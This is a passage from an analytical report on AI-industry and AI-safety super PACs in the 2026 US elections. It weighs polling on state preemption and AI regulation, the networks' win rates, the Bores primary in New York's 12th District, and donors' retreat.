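Some of these questions measure more than one thing. People may have disliked using a military spending bill for an unrelated purpose, whatever they thought of preemption. "Weaken" is the Tech Oversight Project's word for what the draft would do, and the draft's sponsors would be unlikely to accept it.

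The AI Policy Institute's question is more useful because it has a middle option, chosen by half the sample, that would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law. The institute adds this group to those who would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and concludes that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. But the middle group could equally be added to the 16 percent who would bar state rules now, which would make 66 percent who would accept an end to state authority once Congress has passed a law. The results suggest that most voters dislike preemption with nothing in its place, but that many would accept it as part of a real federal law. Public First takes a similar position, accepting preemption if the federal law is strong enough.

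Voters also disagree about who should regulate AI. In the December Fox News poll, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. About 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. In May 2026, Fox instead asked 1,002 respondents to rate each body's responsibility separately. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 54 percent assigned a great deal of responsibility to the industry, 51 percent to the federal government and 39 percent to the states.

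The industry may have polled well partly because respondents had no more attractive alternative. Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, and included independent experts from outside government and industry as an option. Those experts came first with 48 percent, followed by a new federal agency with 33 percent, while AI companies got 21 percent.

### What the network's own poll asked

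Leading the Future has also released a poll, on a different subject. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reported in May that 52 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact and 36 percent a negative one. RMG Research, founded by the pollster Scott Rasmussen, surveyed 1,000 registered voters online. Axios described the polling as "from the group", so the network was in effect the sponsor.

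The results Axios reported concern AI's impact and include nothing about regulation, safeguards or preemption, so they cannot disprove the polling gap. People who are optimistic about AI often also want rules for it. Among people who told Navigator they love the technology, 57 percent wanted more regulation.

The network's figure is unusually favourable even on AI's impact. Two months earlier, RMG had done the fieldwork for the Napolitan survey, which Napolitan News Service paid for. In that survey, 39 percent of voters said programs like ChatGPT were good for America, 39 percent said they were bad, 12 percent said neither and 11 percent were unsure. Annenberg asked about AI's impact on the country over ten years and included an option for equal parts good and bad. In its results, 18 percent expected a positive impact, 39 percent a negative one and 35 percent an equal mix. The questions differ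 too much for an exact comparison, but many people seem to choose a middle answer when they can.

The AI Policy Institute, which favours mandatory standards, found the largest majority for them when the alternative was no regulation, with voters choosing the standards by 78 to 8 percent. The institute described the standards as preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, and the alternative as leaving all responsibility for illegal activity to users. Hardly anyone in this dispute publicly argues for no regulation, and Leading the Future says it doesn't. When the choice was between required and voluntary government review of the most capable models, which is closer to the real disagreement, voters preferred required review by 65 to 22 percent.

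Support for federal oversight was lowest, at 59 to 23 percent, when the institute asked simply whether people supported national-security testing. Support varied by 19 points, but a majority favored oversight each time. The institute drew its sample from opt-in panels and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. It has published the full wording of its questions.

People close to both networks have also sponsored polls. Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future backer, founded the Cicero Institute, whose *Keeping America at the Forefront of AI Innovation* presented a February 2025 survey of 1,170 likely voters as a rejection of "patchwork state regulations", six months before Leading the Future launched with the same complaint. On the other side, Public First's Brad Carson has led Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI (2026) told Republican voters that President Trump could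 make China accept rules ensuring that "America, not China, sets the global standard," and then asked whether they would support him. Few Republicans were likely to say no to a question worded that way.

### Whether it affects their vote

AI's salience, meaning how much the issue weighs in people's votes, is low but has risen quickly. When Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 7 percent included AI in December 2025, 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. The October figure put AI level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation and the cost of living (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and healthcare (41 percent).

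People can be very worried about AI without ranking it highly as an issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a poll of 1,502 registered voters that a new organisation launched by Bores commissioned in September. Bores had reason to hope AI would rank higher, which makes the result more believable.

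Some polls seem to show a much larger effect. In October, Inquire, a Republican pollster's firm, surveyed about 500 likely voters in each of Iowa and Ohio. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* that over 70 percent in both states would be more likely to back a Senate candidate who supported AI safety measures. Inquire did not disclose in its memo who paid for the poll. The Tech Oversight Project found that 43 percent of voters in Obernolte's district and 58 percent in Trahan's would be less likely to support a candidate who favoured weakening state laws on catastrophic risk.

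Such questions cover only AI, whereas voters in a real election weigh it against party, prices and everything else they know about the candidates. Many respondents probably say "more likely" to mean that they approve. A Republican who says it about safety measures may still not intend to vote for a Democrat.

Neither party has a clear advantage in public trust on AI. In AP-NORC's September survey, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Inquire's respondents were also closely split, 43 to 43 percent in Iowa and 43 to 39 percent for the Republicans in Ohio. Voters who want tougher rules therefore have no obvious party to support, and a candidate who opposes such rules probably risks less than a 70 percent majority in favor would suggest.

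## Whether the spending worked

Election spending can succeed if a group's candidates win, if its money made them win, or if lawmakers change their proposals because they fear the group or want its support. Leading the Future's candidates won nearly all their primaries. There is little evidence that its money decided many races, and even less evidence that it has made lawmakers soften AI bills.

### How many of its candidates won

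By July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates the network had backed had won their primaries, according to CNBC. One had lost and two had yet to face voters, so its candidates had won 96 percent of the decided contests.

A high win rate is less impressive when most of the races were safe. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) sorts the contests that crypto and AI super PACs entered by how competitive they were. It counts a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party, and a primary as competitive if polls were close. Of 171 contests, 105 were safe and received 18 percent of the money, while 44 were competitive and received 72 percent. A win rate gives every race equal weight, so many cheap wins in safe races can hide expensive defeats.

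Fairshake's record shows how much a network's win rate can depend on which races it enters. The crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. AI groups spent differently. White puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Sledge found that the two main AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly where the outcome was in doubt, but $21.3 million of that went on Alex Bores's race alone.

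Leading the Future spread its money thinly across its other candidates. Tech Influence Watch's *Networks*, part of White's tracker, showed $24.7 million of spending in July, including about $8 million against Democrats, which matches what the network spent on Bores. The remaining $16.5 million averages just under $600,000 for each of CNBC's 28 candidates. Some of them needed little help, such as Dan Koh, on whom Think Big spent more than $700,000 in a Massachusetts House primary that he led by 15 to 20 points.

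Candidates who win a primary can also still lose the general election. The network spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary in North Carolina. The July figure includes her as a success, but she lost in November.

In Florida, both networks supported Byron Donalds, the Republican front-runner for governor. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Leading the Future pledged $5 million to help him and that Public First ran ads for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption. A win for Donalds would have improved both networks' records without showing whose policy was more popular.

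### The primary in New York's 12th District

The 12th District, in Manhattan, is safely Democratic, so the June 23 primary in effect chose Congressman Jerry Nadler's successor. By mid-February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages attacking Bores. Public First's Democratic arm then entered the race with $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Both sides spent many times these amounts before the vote. Published totals differ because they cover different groups.

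| Source | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkins | Nearly $19 million for Bores, $8 million against | Three AI super PACs supporting him, and Leading the Future |
| Stan | About $15 million for Bores, over $8.1 million against | Public First and Leading the Future |
| Sledge | $21.3 million for and against combined | Public First and Leading the Future |

Jenkins attributes $13 million of the support to Jobs and Democracy and $285,000 to Guardrails Alliance. That $13 million plus Leading the Future's $8 million is almost exactly Sledge's total. Stan's figure for Public First is about $2 million higher. AI groups spent far more for Bores than against him on either count that separates the two sides.

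Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Bores came a close second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, finished a distant third. Lasher was the favourite and had help from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. AI companies' money therefore paid for only part of the campaigning that voters saw.

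If Leading the Future did cause the defeat, it gained little in policy. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* noted that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he told both AI camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Some of Bores's allies think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved. Calvin thinks the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," in a remark Bot Mutiny quotes from The Intercept.

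The timing is consistent with Calvin's explanation, but also with others. Bores began as a little-known legislator, and such candidates often gain once voters start paying attention. He also had nearly $19 million of spending in his favor. To separate the effect of the attacks from that of the support, Calvin would need polls taken after the first attack ads but before the large sums arrived on Bores's side.

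The attacks probably helped Bores indirectly. Public First exists to counter Leading the Future, and it very likely wouldn't have put $13 million into one House primary if its rival had ignored him. But Public First's money also exposed Bores to criticism. Fortune (2026) reported that in a June debate, Lasher suggested Bores would be beholden to the technology companies supporting his campaign.

The attacks may have both raised Bores's profile and cost him the seat. He lost by a few thousand votes, and $8 million of advertising, some of it tying him to immigration enforcement, could have swayed that many voters. Josh Vlasto didn't claim credit when Axios asked about the result. He said the network would keep backing candidates who favour a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails." Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat,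 but Vlasto's short statement is weak evidence for that.

### Illinois and the November elections

The network's one early defeat came in Illinois in March. Think Big spent more than $1 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013. Brown (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that Public First's affiliate Jobs and Democracy spent about $1 million against him and that Donna Miller, a county commissioner, won. Because the two sides spent similar amounts, Jackson's conviction may have mattered more than the spending.

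The headline on Brown's article said the two industries "mostly lost" in Illinois, but the largest loss was crypto's. Fairshake spent more than $10 million trying to defeat the Senate candidate Juliana Stratton. *Tech super PACs spend a lot, win less* (2026), an article from The Hill copied on QOSHE, called Leading the Future's own results mixed. CNBC lists Jackson as the only candidate backed by the network to lose a primary by July, so any others the network backed in Illinois must have won.

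Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan. The competitive race with the most spending was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." White gives a lower total for AI money supporting Graham, nearly $4.1 million, which includes spending on her primary runoff.

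The day after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, listed twelve competitive races with a declared winner. She counted nine as losses for the side that crypto and AI super PACs had backed, but three of those involved only crypto money. AI groups had spent in nine of the twelve races:

| AI group | Whom it supported or opposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
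| Leading the Future | For Graham (South Carolina Senate); for Buckhout (North Carolina 1st District), in the primary only | Both lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | For the Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas | All four lost |
| Public First | Against Gabe Evans (Colorado 8th District) | Evans lost |
| Public First | For Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) and Rhett Marques (Alabama 2nd District), in the primaries only | Ricketts won, Marques lost |
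| Guardrails Alliance | Against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |

Every AI-backed candidate on this list who lost was a Republican who lost to a Democrat. The list therefore can't separate the effect of AI money from the effect of party in a year when Democrats won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas. Other rich donors also did badly that night. Gioino (2026) reported in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* that Elon Musk's pick lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

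Super PACs also choose where to spend, and they have an obvious reason to help allies who are in trouble. Graham lost despite $4.8 million in support, but she might have lost by more without it, so her defeat doesn't show that the money was useless.

Anger over data centres is another possible cause. Stan reported that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits that anger with helping Democrats win. The ballot measures are clearer evidence of opinion than the candidate races, because each put a single subject to voters. But someone can oppose a data centre because of its effect on electricity bills or water without having a view on whether AI developers should report incidents.

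A useful test of the "Data Center Darline" attack in South Carolina would be to compare Graham's vote share with those of other Republicans on the same ballot. They all faced the same national swing, so if she did noticeably worse, the attack would be a more plausible reason, though her qualities as a candidate could still explain some of the gap.

### Whether lawmakers change what they propose

The network could lose most competitive races and still get what it wants if lawmakers fear becoming its next target. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reported the view that pro-AI interests wanted to make an "early and brutal example" of anyone who opposed them. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the message was a warning to politicians who lead a push for AI regulation without the industry's input.

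Lasher's victory narrows that warning. He co-sponsored the same law as Bores, and Leading the Future did not campaign against him. A cautious legislator might conclude that voting for safeguards is fairly safe but writing them attracts an $8 million attack. If enough legislators thought so, they would introduce fewer or weaker bills, even though a majority would vote for stronger ones.

The main precedent is the crypto industry's election spending. After Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024, the crypto super PAC Fairshake claimed credit, and Congress passed the stablecoin law the following year. Some members may have voted for it because they feared being targeted, but the industry also offered rewards. In 2026, crypto groups spent about $1 million on each of three House Democrats in safe or likely seats who had voted for the industry's main bills. Some members also agreed with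 the policy on its merits. The law's passage is consistent with deterrence, but showing how much fear contributed would require evidence about individual votes.

The precedent looks weaker now that Brown has returned to the Senate, winning in November despite $64 million of crypto spending against him. Grigera Naón wrote in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (2026) that the losses upended a seemingly reliable formula for turning money into political power. White argues that Fairshake's influence depends on lawmakers fearing it, and that they now have much less reason to. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method, so legislators may take its threats less seriously too.

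Researchers could look for the same effect in AI policy even if no lawmaker admits to it. If the threat works, lawmakers who might face a difficult primary should have sponsored fewer strict AI bills after August 2025 than colleagues who were retiring or had no serious challenger. Emails or testimony from staff could show whether a sponsor cut a provision because of the super PAC.

The evidence so far mostly suggests that the spending did not have a strong effect. Brad Carson told CNBC in July that he was seeing more AI bills and more discussion of them. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate seat after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He had campaigned against AI super PAC money and told Axios he would keep working on the issue. This evidence is weak because the number of bills might have grown faster without the threat of super PAC spending, and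 Fiefia could be unusually resistant to pressure.

Congress has also not passed the national law the network was created to win. While Congress does nothing, the state laws the network says it objects to stay in force. Rogelberg writes that a slow-moving Congress favours Leading the Future, which would be true if the network only wanted to avoid federal rules.

### The retreat to safe seats and the donors' doubts

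When Sledge analysed the filings in late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future could have afforded to spend more. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, it had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and reported $34 million in cash across the network. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centre construction.

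Spending on safe seats can't change who wins, but it may be meant to earn the winners' gratitude. White describes this as buying or rewarding loyalty. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, gave a similar aim in friendlier terms, telling Axios in July that its money would help in "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions." The spending makes sense for that purpose, but whether it works will depend on how these members vote on AI bills, and many of them may have agreed with the network already.

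The donors' behaviour is harder to present as a plan. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. They say its new super PAC for data centres, Building the Future, also reported none, but must have raised some after September because it spent $400,000 on Graham.

The network had also counted on $25 million that it never received. It had said that Greg Brockman and his wife would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, and it told *The New York Times* in February that the second half would arrive in the first quarter. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time," according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The public learned of this only at the end of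 September.

Brockman explained in his message that he felt terrible about how the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI and distracting its staff. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had stated publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. Employees had criticised his gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation, and in July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the reversal to their pressure. The network therefore lost a donor because of its campaign's effect on his company, whatever he thought of its results. He had said in May that he did not agree with all of its spending decisions.

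In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, presented this as an admission of failure. Altman had a reason to be harsh, since the general election was a month away and OpenAI was trying to distance itself from the network. Still, OpenAI's investors and president had supplied most of the network's known money, and it would have been easier for him to say nothing.

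### Public First on the same tests

Public First's early win rate was almost as high as its rival's, and about as uninformative. CNBC counted 11 races by July, and Bores was the only loser, for a win rate of 91 percent. But over 60 percent of the network's spending was on Bores. Jobs and Democracy spent $13 million on him, and Tech Influence Watch put the network's total spending at $20.8 million in July.

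Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the group wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion." The winner does support the RAISE Act, but he won without the group's help.

In November, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Stan, citing a tally by Fortune, reported that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. Public First's best result was in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans and the Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated him. Rutinel also benefited from the national swing and from $977,000 of support in his primary from another super PAC focused mainly on AI regulation. If the swing fairly excuses Graham's defeat, it also reduces the credit Public First can take for Rutinel's win. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win his primary, but he lost in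 November even though the redrawn district favoured Republicans.

Public First is supposed to influence lawmakers mainly by encouraging them. In July it announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress it considered supportive of "AI security and accountability." A legislator who expects such help may be more willing to sponsor a strict bill, but Public First has not always sided with the candidates who wanted the strictest rules. Brown reported that in Illinois both Think Big and Jobs and Democracy opposed progressives who called for relatively heavy regulation.

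The increase in AI bills that Carson described may not show that encouragement from a super PAC works. CNBC linked the increase to growing concern about powerful new models, including Anthropic's own Mythos and Claude Fable, and lawmakers might have responded to those models without any super PAC.
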